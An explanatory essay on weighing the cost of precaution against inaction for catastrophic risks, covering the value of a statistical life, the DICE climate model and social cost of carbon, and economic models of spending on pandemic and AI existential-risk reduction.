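# Weighing the cost of precaution against the cost of inaction for catastrophic technological risks

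## What is being weighed: the price of inaction and the price of policy

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge a public decision by comparing, in money, what people would gain from it with what they would give up. Government agencies use it for rules about air pollution, drinking water and road safety, where the harm is familiar and the statistics are fairly good. Economists and lawyers have also applied it to disasters that are rare or have never happened, such as an engineered pandemic, an abrupt change of climate, or an artificial intelligence that escapes human control. The calculation is the same for these disasters, but the numbers used in it are much harder to defend.

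McCabe (2026), in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, traces the American practice of cost-benefit analysis to President Reagan, who in 1981 told agencies to regulate only if the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, still in force, added effects that are hard to quantify. The White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its manual for these analyses, in 2023, but withdrew the revision in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, applied the method in *Catastrophe* (2004) to the larger dangers of asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, compared the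 cost of cutting emissions with the damage from letting the climate warm.

### Two courses of action, one baseline

An analyst compares a future in which the government adopts a policy with one in which it does not. The future without the policy is the baseline, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2017) defines as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action". The baseline is therefore a forecast rather than a description of today. If companies would have installed a safeguard anyway, the analyst attributes neither the added safety nor the expense to a rule requiring it.

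Since nobody knows whether the disaster will happen, the comparison uses expected values, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A 1% chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $1. The price of inaction is the expected loss under the baseline, summed over every harm that might occur. The price of policy is everything people give up by taking the precaution, including money and lost or delayed benefits, plus any new risks the precaution creates.

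A policy seldom removes a danger altogether, so its benefit is only the part of the price of inaction that it takes away. Write p₀ for the catastrophe probability on the baseline, p₁ for the probability with the policy, L for the size of the loss and C for the price of policy. The policy passes if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

As EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains, passing the test means only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers. The winners do not have to pay that compensation, and the test does not account for who wins and who loses.

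### Putting deaths into the sum

To compare deaths with dollars, economists start from willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. In EPA's example, we suppose that 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the reduction would prevent one death among them on average. The $10 million they would pay to prevent one expected death is called the value of a statistical life (VSL).

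The value of a statistical life summarises how people trade money against small risks of death. It does not measure what a group would pay to save a particular person from certain death, but so many people read it that way that EPA has proposed renaming it. Researchers estimate it by asking people about these trades or by observing their choices. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, mention purchases of smoke alarms and bike helmets, and the extra pay that workers get for servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mostly on the wage evidence. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. A round figure of $10 million is consistent with these estimates.

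### A worked example

Suppose a technology carries a 1.0% chance of killing 10 million people in a disaster at the end of year ten. A proposed rule would cost $20 billion a year for those ten years and lower the chance to 0.7%. At a VSL of $10 million, the disaster would be a loss of $100 trillion.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Expected deaths | 100,000 | 70,000 |
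| Expected loss | $1,000bn | $700bn |
| Cost of the rule | $0 | $200bn |
| Expected loss plus cost | $1,000bn | $900bn |

The price of inaction is $1 trillion. The rule reduces that by $300 billion and costs $200 billion, for a net benefit of $100 billion before discounting. Discounting, which gives less weight to later costs and benefits, matters here because the spending starts in year one and the disaster would come in year ten.

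The totals are ordinary amounts per person, though they look outlandish when added up. If all the deaths would occur in a country of 330 million people, each person pays about $600 over the decade to cut their risk of being killed by roughly 1 in 11,000. At the assumed VSL, that cut is worth about $900 to them.

Break-even analysis uses the same figures to calculate how much the rule would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe to justify its cost. Here that is $200 billion divided by $100 trillion, or 0.2 percentage points. This is often the more useful number, because no experiment could show that a rule lowers a chance from 1.0% to 0.7%, but people who disagree about the exact effect may still agree on whether it is bigger or smaller than 0.2 points.

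Shulman and Thornley make this kind of argument for a package of measures in the United States (prototype vaccines, pathogen detection, steps to lower nuclear risk, and AI safety research). They estimate that it would cost under $400 billion over a decade and expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with a low value of a statistical life ($7 million) and a steep 7% discount rate, those lives are worth $646 billion. The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point figure, which they defend as a low bar but do not measure; their best guess is 0.5. On their other cautious figures, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so it would still be worth funding if it achieved two thirds of their claimed minimum, but not if it achieved half.

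### Where precaution and the sum part company

The rival precautionary approach starts from the threat of serious harm rather than from a calculation. In the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ...". GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, a commentary on the text, calls this the first global codification of the precautionary approach.

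The Rio wording is milder than "better safe than sorry". It rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay, but only for "cost-effective" measures, so a government could follow it and still weigh costs against benefits. Stricter versions of the precautionary principle don't allow this. One of them, which decision theorists call maxmin, requires choosing the option with the least bad worst case, however improbable that case is.

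*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) describes a new heart drug that has passed its trials and will most likely save thousands of lives in ten years. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term harm to millions of users. Under maxmin, the regulator must reject the drug. Comparing expected deaths with expected lives saved strongly favors approval. Even if the hidden harm killed 5 million people, a 0.001% chance of it comes to 50 expected deaths.

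Cost-benefit analysis can also reject a rule that strict precaution would adopt. If the rule in the worked example lowered the chance of disaster only from 1.0% to 0.9%, its benefit would fall to $100 billion, less than its $200 billion cost, and it would fail the test. A supporter of strict precaution would still adopt it, because 10 million lives are at stake and the rule makes them a little safer. The cost-benefit result depends on how much risk a policy removes and how much it costs, while the case for strict precaution depends mainly on how bad things could get. Phillips-Robins favors cost-benefit analysis, though he wants a written justification alongside it. Defenders of precaution reply that for the worst dangers nobody can be sure the probabilities are right.

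### Three faults in setting up

An analyst can spoil the comparison before reaching the difficult numbers by treating inaction as free. Phillips-Robins points out that doing nothing is itself a policy choice, an implicit bet that the policy would cost more than it is worth. In the worked example, that choice carries an expected loss of $1 trillion. He found in 2022 that no public regulatory assessment in the United States had tried to value pandemic mitigation or the regulation of hostile AI.

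In January 2026, EPA changed how it weighs costs and benefits in a rule on power-plant turbines. KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the agency stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain, but kept quantifying the costs to industry. The agency maintains that it still considers health. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) adds in its defence that the Clean Air Act directs EPA to set limits without weighing industry's costs against health benefits in dollars, so its legal duty has not changed. That may be right about the law, but the comparison is still skewed. Uncertain benefits can be reported as a wide range. Leaving them blank beside the dollar costs in effect counts them as zero, so any weakening of a rule looks like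 a saving. The omitted amounts can be large. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the harm from the extra air pollution caused by repealing US standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion, on top of the climate benefits lost.

Another mistake is to treat a policy as all-or-nothing. Most rules can be made stricter or looser, and each increase in strictness is worthwhile only if its marginal benefit (what the increase gains) exceeds its marginal cost (what it takes). Suppose that in the worked example, the first $10 billion a year cuts the risk by 0.25 points and the second $10 billion cuts it by only 0.05. The full rule still passes, with $300 billion in benefits against $200 billion in costs. But its first half yields $250 billion for $100 billion, while its second half yields only $50 billion for another $100 billion. The half-strength rule is therefore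 better by $50 billion, which a yes-or-no vote on the full rule would not reveal.

A well-known example is the "inverse cost-benefit analysis" in Posner's book, which divides a government's annual spending against a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability of the disaster that the spending implies. The American magazine Reason reported a talk in which he put the loss from a plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion and compared it with federal research spending of $2 billion a year. The implied probability is 1 in 500,000 a year, so anyone who thinks an attack is more likely than that should apparently want to spend more.

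In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) objects that this compares totals. Let E be the spending and P(E) the probability that remains. The total cost to society is E + P(E) × L, which is smallest when one more dollar of spending lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar. If each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by a%, the best level is E = a × P × L. Posner's ratio gives the right answer only when a equals 1. If no known measure lowers the probability, a is zero and the best level of spending is zero, however large the loss. Parson is still lenient about the shortcut because Posner used it only for rough comparisons between numbers that were far apart.

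The remaining fault is leaving out unintended effects. EPA (2024) holds in its guidelines that an analysis should in principle cover every benefit and cost that results from a policy, and cites the budget office's advice to "look beyond the obvious". Some omissions make a precaution look worse than it is. Measures against an extinction-level pandemic also protect against ordinary ones. Using a figure of $16 trillion for the damage from COVID-19 to the United States, Shulman and Thornley estimate that lowering the yearly chance of a repeat by 0.2 percentage points would by itself justify spending $32 billion a year.

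With a new technology, the larger omissions tend to be on the cost side. The same two authors concede that very cautious regulation could deprive people now alive of cures and other improvements. The surplus in the worked example is $100 billion, or 10,000 statistical lives. The rule would erase that surplus if it held back a medical advance that would have saved 1,000 people a year over the decade, or if it raised the chance of some other disaster of equal size by 0.1 percentage points.

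Sometimes the only downside of a precaution is the benefit it forgoes. Posner considered a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory that, according to a remote and disputed theory, might set off a reaction that destroys the Earth. The only evident precaution was not to run it, which meant giving up a net benefit that he put at $400 million to avoid an expected loss of $500 million. Parson shows that this case against running the collider is weakly supported. If the probability of catastrophe is set at the upper limit calculated by a team at CERN, the European laboratory, the expected loss drops to $10 million and the collider should run. Phillips-Robins considers research on novel pathogens even harder to weigh, because it might cause the next pandemic or provide the means to stop it, and a ban would remove both possibilities.

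## How climate economics compares mitigation costs with damages

Climate change is a danger that grows gradually, so climate economists have to ask how much precaution to take as well as whether to take any. Their best-known tool for comparing mitigation costs with damages is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first built around 1990. DICE is an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, emissions, temperature and damages. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the current version, DICE-2023. It has only about fifteen main equations, so a reader can follow the whole model.

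### From output to temperature

DICE treats the world as a single economy that produces a single good. Output before any climate losses, Y, depends on capital, labor and productivity. People consume part of it and invest the rest. Producing it causes emissions:

E = σ × Y × (1 − μ)

Here σ is the emissions per dollar of output without any climate policy, and μ, the control rate, is the share of emissions that policy avoids, so net emissions are zero when μ = 1. The full model adds emissions from land use and other greenhouse gases. σ falls by about 1.5% a year at first. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that the world's current policies achieve a control rate of only about 5%, which corresponds to a carbon price of $6 a tonne.

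Oceans and land absorb some emissions, and the rest build up in the air. The share absorbed shrinks as total emissions grow. In one comparison of carbon-cycle models, 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. DICE-2023 is the first version of the DICE model to account for this decline in absorption.

Each doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration eventually warms the planet by about 3.0 °C, but the warming is delayed because the deep ocean heats slowly. A tonne emitted today therefore does almost no harm this year and a little harm in each of many later years.

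### Damages and abatement

The damage function converts warming into lost output:

Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

Ω is the share of world output lost, T is the warming in degrees Celsius since 1765, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ are numbers that the modellers estimate. In the working-paper version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) set ψ₁ to zero and ψ₂ to 0.003467. Warming of 3 °C then costs 3.1% of output. Because the temperature is squared, each degree costs more than the one before. The second costs about 1.0% of output, the third 1.7% and the fourth 2.4%.

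The abatement function gives the cost of cutting emissions:

Λ = θ₁μ^θ₂

Λ is the share of output spent on abatement, θ₁ is the share needed to eliminate emissions, and θ₂ sets how steeply the cost rises as emissions cuts deepen. In 2020, θ₁ was about 11%, and θ₂ is 2.6. Halving emissions in 2020 would therefore have cost about 1.8% of output. This is less than a fifth of the cost of eliminating them, because countries would start with the cheapest measures. The cost of eliminating emissions falls to 2.7% of output by 2100 as technology improves.

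Both losses come out of the same output. What remains for people to consume or invest is

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω)Y

A higher control rate increases the cost of policy (Λ) today and reduces the cost of inaction (Ω) later, with both measured as shares of income.

### The last tonne

To choose between emissions paths, DICE adds up the welfare of everyone over several centuries:

W = Σ N(t) × Π(t) × c(t)^(1−η) / (1 − η)

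N is population and c is consumption per person. The curvature of utility, η, makes an extra dollar count for less when people are richer. Π is the discount factor, which gives less weight to later welfare. The computer searches for the path of control rates and investment that maximizes W.

An extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted this year slightly raises the temperature, and so the damage, in every later year. The present value of all that extra damage is the social cost of carbon. Society gains by avoiding a tonne if doing so costs less than that. Each further tonne costs a little more to avoid, so on the best path society cuts emissions until the cost of the last tonne avoided equals the social cost of carbon. A carbon tax set at that level would lead companies to the same point, since each would cut emissions for as long as cutting was cheaper than paying the tax.

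The abatement function gives the cost of the last tonne directly. A control rate of μ avoids μσY tonnes and costs θ₁μ^θ₂Y dollars. Dividing the increase in cost by the increase in tonnes gives

cost of the last tonne = θ₁θ₂μ^(θ₂−1) / σ = B × μ^1.6

where B is the cost of the last tonne when emissions reach zero. Nordhaus calls it the price of the backstop, a technology or set of technologies that could replace all fossil fuels. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at $515 a tonne in 2050, the median from more detailed energy models.

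In 2050, avoiding the last tonne would cost about $39 at a control rate of 20% and about $227 at 60%. The social cost of carbon on the optimal path is $125 that year, so 20% is too little abatement and 60% is too much. DICE's optimal rate is 39%. At that rate the formula gives a cost of $114, close to the reported carbon price of $115 and about a tenth below the social cost of carbon.

### What DICE-2023 recommends

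Under the cost-benefit optimum in DICE-2023, warming reaches 2.6 °C by 2100. Barrage and Nordhaus compare this optimum with current policies, with countries' Paris Agreement pledges (extended beyond 2030 by assumption), and with a path that must stay below 2 °C. Monetary values are in 2019 dollars.

| | Warming in 2100 | Carbon price in 2050 | Damage in 2100, share of output | Gain over current policies |
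|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 3.6 °C | about $12 | 4.4% | – |
| Paris pledges, extended | about 3 °C | $63 | 3.1% | $85 trillion |
| Cost-benefit optimum | 2.6 °C | $115 | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
| 2 °C limit | 2 °C | $200 | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

The 2 °C limit achieves 90% of the gain of the optimal policy and falls short of it by about 0.2% of the present value of the world's consumption. People who argue about whether the limit is "economically justified" tend to overlook these results, which are in the table's last column. Measured against the optimum, staying with current policies costs ten times as much as choosing the 2 °C limit. The paper describes the possible outcomes as a hill with a flat top, so small departures from the best path cost little.

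Limiting warming to 1.5 °C was infeasible in the model because it would have required either a 75% fall in output or an implausibly fast cut in emissions.

All the gains assume that every country takes part from 2025 and charges the same carbon price, which the authors themselves call highly optimistic. The optimum is also sensitive to two inputs, as the social cost of carbon for 2020 makes plain:

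| Assumption | Social cost of carbon, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Discount rate of 5% | $32 |
| Discount rate of 4% | $49 |
| DICE-2023 baseline | $66 |
| Discount rate of 3% | $87 |
| Damage of 9% of output at 3 °C | $124 |
| Discount rate of 2% | $176 |
| Discount rate of 1% | $485 |

The 2 °C limit passes the cost-benefit test with a 2% discount rate or with the steeper damages from Howard and Sterner's survey of the literature. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (2020) reached a similar result by putting a harsher, statistically estimated damage function into the 2013 version of DICE. DICE's results in earlier decades therefore favored moderate warming because of the damages and discount rates Nordhaus put into it, not because of the model's structure.

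### The Stern Review's answer

The Stern Review, published as *The Economics of Climate Change*, estimates that inaction would be equivalent to losing at least 5% of world GDP each year, "now and forever", and perhaps 20% or more if a wider range of risks is included, while action could cost around 1%.

The Review took a stream of losses that starts small and becomes very large in later centuries, and converted it into the constant yearly loss that would reduce welfare by the same amount. The 5% is that constant loss, so it does not mean that people in 2006 were already that much poorer. The comparison with 1% is also less exact than it appears, because even strong action leaves some of the damage in place.

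The Review also compared costs and damages per tonne of emissions, which is closer to the rule that DICE follows. Resilience's *The dangers* (2006) reports that the Review put the damage from each tonne at $85 or more and the cost of cutting it at less than $25. That is a good argument for cutting more, but it doesn't establish how much more, since the cost per tonne rises with each cut.

At the time, Nordhaus recommended that climate policy start gradually and tighten over the decades. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he attributed the difference between his recommendation and Stern's to the Stern Review's near-zero time discount rate combined with its utility function, and argued that more conventional assumptions would not support extreme immediate action. Results from DICE-2023 support his arithmetic, since lowering the discount rate from 5%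 to 1% raises the social cost of carbon fifteenfold with the climate science unchanged. Whether Stern's rate was wrong is an ethical question as much as an economic one. Weitzman (2007), reviewing the same report, also doubted Stern's low rate, but thought that economists were much less sure of the right rate than they admitted.

Nordhaus's own model has since moved toward Stern. Between the 2016 and 2023 versions, the damage coefficient nearly doubled and the optimal warming fell.

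### Higher damage estimates

The US government's figures have risen by more. Under President Biden, agencies first used an interim social cost of carbon of $51 a tonne from an interagency working group. EPA proposed $190 in 2022 (E&E News, *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon*) and kept that value in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which accompanied a rule on methane from oil and gas wells.

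Mondaq's *The social cost of greenhouse gas emissions is about to get much more expensive* attributes most of the increase to a lower discount rate and better science. The $51 estimate used a 3% rate and the $190 estimate used 2%. In DICE-2023, that change alone doubles the social cost, so updated science and damage estimates would have to explain the remaining factor of nearly two.

At the same discount rate, the main models now largely agree. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) used a model called GIVE to estimate $185 per tonne at 2%, while DICE-2023 gives $176. These estimates and EPA's are not independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. EPA used GIVE as one of its inputs, and all the modellers draw on much the same research. GIVE's estimates also range from $44 to $413 per tonne.

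Adding one neglected harm can greatly change a model's result. *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) added deaths from extreme temperatures to the damages in the 2016 version of DICE, which raised the social cost of carbon for 2020 from $37 to $258.

These estimates mostly come from adding up separate harms, such as those to crops, health and coasts. Other economists estimate the effect of temperature on total GDP, which includes harms that nobody has listed but does not identify them. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig did this in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024). Earlier studies had compared hot and cool years within countries, but Bilal and Känzig used year-to-year changes in global temperature, which are associated with storms, droughts and other extremes that a single country's average temperature doesn't capture. They found that one extra degree lowers world GDP by 12%,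 whereas in DICE, going from 1 °C to 2 °C of warming lowers output by about 1%. They calculated a social cost of carbon above $1,000 a tonne.

If this estimate is right, almost any abatement now available is worth its cost. But the estimate is less certain than its precision suggests. There is only one global average temperature per year, so the sample is small, and a warm year may coincide with an oil shock or a financial crisis. The study controls for such events, but its estimate also depends on the assumption that a lasting rise in temperature has effects like those of the temporary swings in the data.

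*The economic commitment of climate change* (2024), by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, projected that past emissions and inertia had already committed the world to a 19% loss of income within 26 years. Central banks adopted the results for their climate scenarios. Other researchers then found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly influenced the results. Without that data, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted the paper in December 2025. Their corrected figure for mid-century was 17%, close to the original, but with a much wider range of uncertainty. The retraction shows how much a statistical damage function can depend on a few data points, but it does not prove the low estimates right, since 23% is still several times what DICE would give.

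### What the US government does with the number

The social cost of carbon lets officials include emissions in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis without understanding climate models. If a rule avoids a million tonnes of emissions, they enter a benefit of $190 million at EPA's 2023 value, or $51 million at the earlier one. When EPA released its report, the lawyers Bledsoe, Homrighausen and Detrich expected federal agencies to use the new values in future decisions.

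President Trump disbanded the interagency working group and withdrew its estimates on his first day back in office in January 2025. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly requires it. His first administration had kept an estimate but reduced it to between about $1 and $7 a tonne by counting mainly damage inside the United States and using higher discount rates.

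In less than a decade, the official American value went from single digits to $51, then $190, and then to no value at all in most analyses. New evidence explains part of the rise to $190, but not the earlier drop or the later withdrawal. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research group at New York University that supports using the metric, considers EPA's 2023 values the most robust available. Critics argue that the metric is so sensitive to the discount rate that officials have too much freedom to reach the result they want. That is a reasonable complaint about a single figure, but as with EPA's unpriced health benefits from cleaner air, leaving emissions out of the calculation effectively prices them at zero, which no mainstream model supports.

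### Forecasting the cost of abatement

Economists have spent much more effort disputing damages than mitigation costs, even though forecasts of mitigation costs have been demonstrably wrong. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and no projection exceeded 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over a decade, a 2.6% annual decline reduces the cost by about a quarter, while a 15% decline reduces it by about four fifths. Battery packs for electric vehicles followed a similar course, with prices falling by about 90% between 2010 and 2023 in BloombergNEF's surveys.

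One reason for the error is that many models assume abatement costs fall over time regardless of policy. In DICE, the backstop price still declines by 1% a year until 2050 and by 0.1% a year after that, whatever policy governments choose. But solar panels and batteries became cheaper as factories made more of them, so the subsidies that created early demand also reduced the cost of later installations. A model that omits this effect undervalues early action.

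The solar record does not apply directly to the backstop price, which is the cost of cutting the last and hardest tonne. That tonne might come from aviation or cement, where cheap solar panels are only a partial solution. Still, Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their figure is high compared with some estimates. Under the formula for the last tonne, at a carbon price of $115, halving the backstop price B from $515 would raise the control rate in 2050 from 39% to about 60%. Doubling the carbon price would have the same effect, because the control rate depends only on the ratio between the two prices. An error in the cost forecast can therefore distort the answer as much as an equally large error in the damages.

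### Pindyck's objection

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that we learn very little from the models. He mainly criticized the damage function, which converts warming into lost income, calling it "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". Physics constrains, at least roughly, how much warming emissions cause, but nothing comparable constrains the damage function.

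According to Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, modellers chose their damage curves mainly because they expected damages to rise more than proportionally with warming and wanted equations that were easy to handle. The data cannot show which curve is right at high temperatures, because they record how economies responded to small changes in temperature. Several curves fit those data about equally well but give very different damage estimates for warming of 5 or 6 °C.

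The choice of exponent matters enormously there. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, notes that an older version of DICE put the loss from 5 °C of warming at only 6.5% of output, although the planet was only about 5 °C colder than today in the last ice age. DICE squares the temperature, so doubling the warming multiplies the damage by four. Martin Weitzman proposed a function in which the term that dominates at high temperatures has an exponent of about 6.7. Doubling the warming multiplies that term by about 100. (Weitzman's further argument, that the small chance of extreme warming could dominate the whole calculation, is a problem about probabilities and doesn't depend on DICE.)

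DICE-2023 offers Pindyck some support. Of the 3.1% loss at 3 °C, the model's central temperature, 1.6 points come from the authors' survey of published studies, which mostly leave out biodiversity loss, extreme events and social unrest. The other 1.5 points, nearly half the total, come from a single study of tipping points (1.0) and the authors' own judgment about what is missing (0.5).

Barrage and Nordhaus don't deny any of this. They warn against using the function above 4 °C and call the damage module highly uncertain. They argue that a model can be useful without replicating the world, and that a simple one can show clearly how consumption today trades off against consumption later. Other modellers add that a government that refuses to use a damage function must still set a climate policy, and that the policy implies a value for a tonne of emissions even if nobody states it.

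Pindyck accepts that last point. He favors a carbon price and has proposed asking experts directly about the chance and size of a catastrophic loss instead of using a model. *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019) reports his survey, in which the average estimate was above $200 a tonne, or $80 to $100 when he removed the outliers and kept the experts who were most confident. The trimmed values are close to the $87 that DICE gives at a 3% discount rate, and the full average is above the $176 that it gives at 2%. His criticism applies most strongly to the models' apparent precision and to any use of them for extreme warming. It applies less to the modest conclusion that a tonne of carbon dioxide costs far more than the $6 that current policies charge for it.

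### What other technologies can borrow

Two parts of this method apply to any dangerous technology. An analyst can plot the cost of more precaution and the harm that remains as two curves, and should look for the point where one more step of precaution costs as much as the harm it prevents. Parson's correction of Posner's disaster calculations has the same form, but uses the probability of catastrophe instead of temperature.

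The tonne of carbon dioxide is much harder to replace. Anyone can measure it, and it does the same harm whether a power station in Ohio or a cement works in India emits it, so every regulator can use the same estimate of damage per tonne. Artificial intelligence and research on pathogens have no equivalent unit. The nearest candidate for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model, which the European Union's AI Act already uses as a threshold for extra duties. But two models trained with equal computation can differ greatly in what they can do, who can use them and how well their safeguards work, so there is no reason to expect the harm per unit of computation to be even roughly constant.

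Warming also increases gradually with emissions, and damage in DICE rises smoothly with temperature, so policies close to the optimum have similar outcomes and a 2 °C limit costs little more than the optimum. An engineered pathogen, by contrast, either escapes from a laboratory or does not. Precaution changes only the probability of escape, which nobody can measure directly as they can temperature. If that probability jumps once safeguards fall below some level, stopping slightly short of the best policy could cost far more than 0.2% of the world's consumption.

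## Putting a value on lives and on human extinction

An analyst can price a disaster that could kill everyone in the same way as the one in the worked example, by multiplying the expected deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL). This assumes that a figure inferred from small, separate risks of around 1 in 10,000 still holds for much larger ones, and that everyone's death is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Two recent calculations rely on these assumptions to very different degrees.

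### A package against three dangers

Shulman and Thornley, whose proposed measures served above as an example of break-even analysis, start from the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war). They convert these into a chance of about 1.85% per decade that a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

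They price the package item by item. Ten years of the pandemic measures in President Biden's 2023 budget would cost about $176 billion, and a national network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens about $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear measures and for AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of the money goes to pandemics, so we can infer little about AI safety research alone from the result for the whole package.

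Their cautious case assumes a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of catastrophe, a VSL of $7 million and a 7% discount rate, which makes the benefit 1.6 times the cost. The ratio rises to about 8 with their best guess of a 0.5-percentage-point cut, and to 20 if they also use the Department of Transportation's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate.

None of this gives weight to the distant future. By their count, 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and that share alone is worth $517 billion on the cautious assumptions. They therefore claim that a government can justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes without appealing to future generations.

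The case for the cautious version is weaker under the values that health economists use. American researchers often judge a medical treatment by whether it costs less than $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, meaning a year of life in full health. At $100,000 per year of life, the package's benefit is about $412 billion, barely more than its cost, and at $50,000 the package would fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley answer that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and has not changed since the mid-1990s despite inflation. They believe that many of the individual measures would still pass.

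The whole package can have a good ratio of benefit to cost even if parts of it aren't worth their cost, as with the full-strength rule in the worked example. Suppose the better half of the $400 billion buys 0.09 of the 0.1 points and the other half buys only 0.01. On the cautious assumptions, the first $200 billion then buys benefits worth about $580 billion, and the second $200 billion buys benefits worth about $65 billion.

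Thornley accepts that a more detailed analysis would need to deal with this. He replies that the cautious version understates the case at every step. It rounds the cost up, counts all the spending at the start and the benefit only at the end of the decade, and leaves out the smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent. With more reasonable inputs, he thinks it plausible that each measure would pass on its own. That may be so, but it depends on the 0.5-point guess being roughly right and the effect being spread fairly evenly. In the example, five times the effect would make the weaker half worth about $325 billion, which is enough to pass.

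However, nobody has estimated the effect of each measure, and adopting one can reduce the benefit of another. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with a 1% risk from engineered pathogens. Safer laboratory research and a detection network would each halve it. The first measure the government adopts would therefore lower the risk by half a percentage point, but the second would lower it by only a quarter of a point.

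### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), narrows the problem to AI and asks for the best amount of spending rather than whether a given package passes. He assumes that companies will develop AI in any case. (He had asked in 2024 how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth, which is a separate problem.)

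In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x of it on making AI safer and consumes the rest, c. Extinction may strike once, at the end of a period of T years, with a probability p(x) that falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × βV

where u is the welfare from consumption, V is the welfare of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it to the present. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good in either use:

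u′(c) = −p′(x) × βV

This is the model's first-order condition. The left side is the welfare lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of staying alive. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) × c gives

x / c = a × p × v

Here a is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life as a multiple of consumption. This is the same rule Parson used to correct Posner, E = a × P × L, except that Jones measures spending and losses relative to a person's consumption.

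For a rough answer, Jones puts in values that he considers low. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. He takes the risk to be 1%, and supposes that 1% more spending would lower it by 0.01% of itself. Then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In his January 2025 draft, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least 1.8% of GDP. By March he had changed this to "could be optimal". The weaker wording is right, because the first factor is a guess, and he claims only that it is plausible.

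The full model needs a curve that links spending to risk. Jones assumes that money can remove only a share φ of the initial risk p₀, and that each further dollar removes less than the one before:

p(x) = p₀ × (1 − φ) + p₀ × φ × e^(−kx)

In his baseline, p₀ is 1% and φ is one half. He sets k, the effectiveness of spending, so that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. This would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. The danger arrives after ten years, and the curvature of utility, η, is 2.

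| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of a life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
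| Some concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

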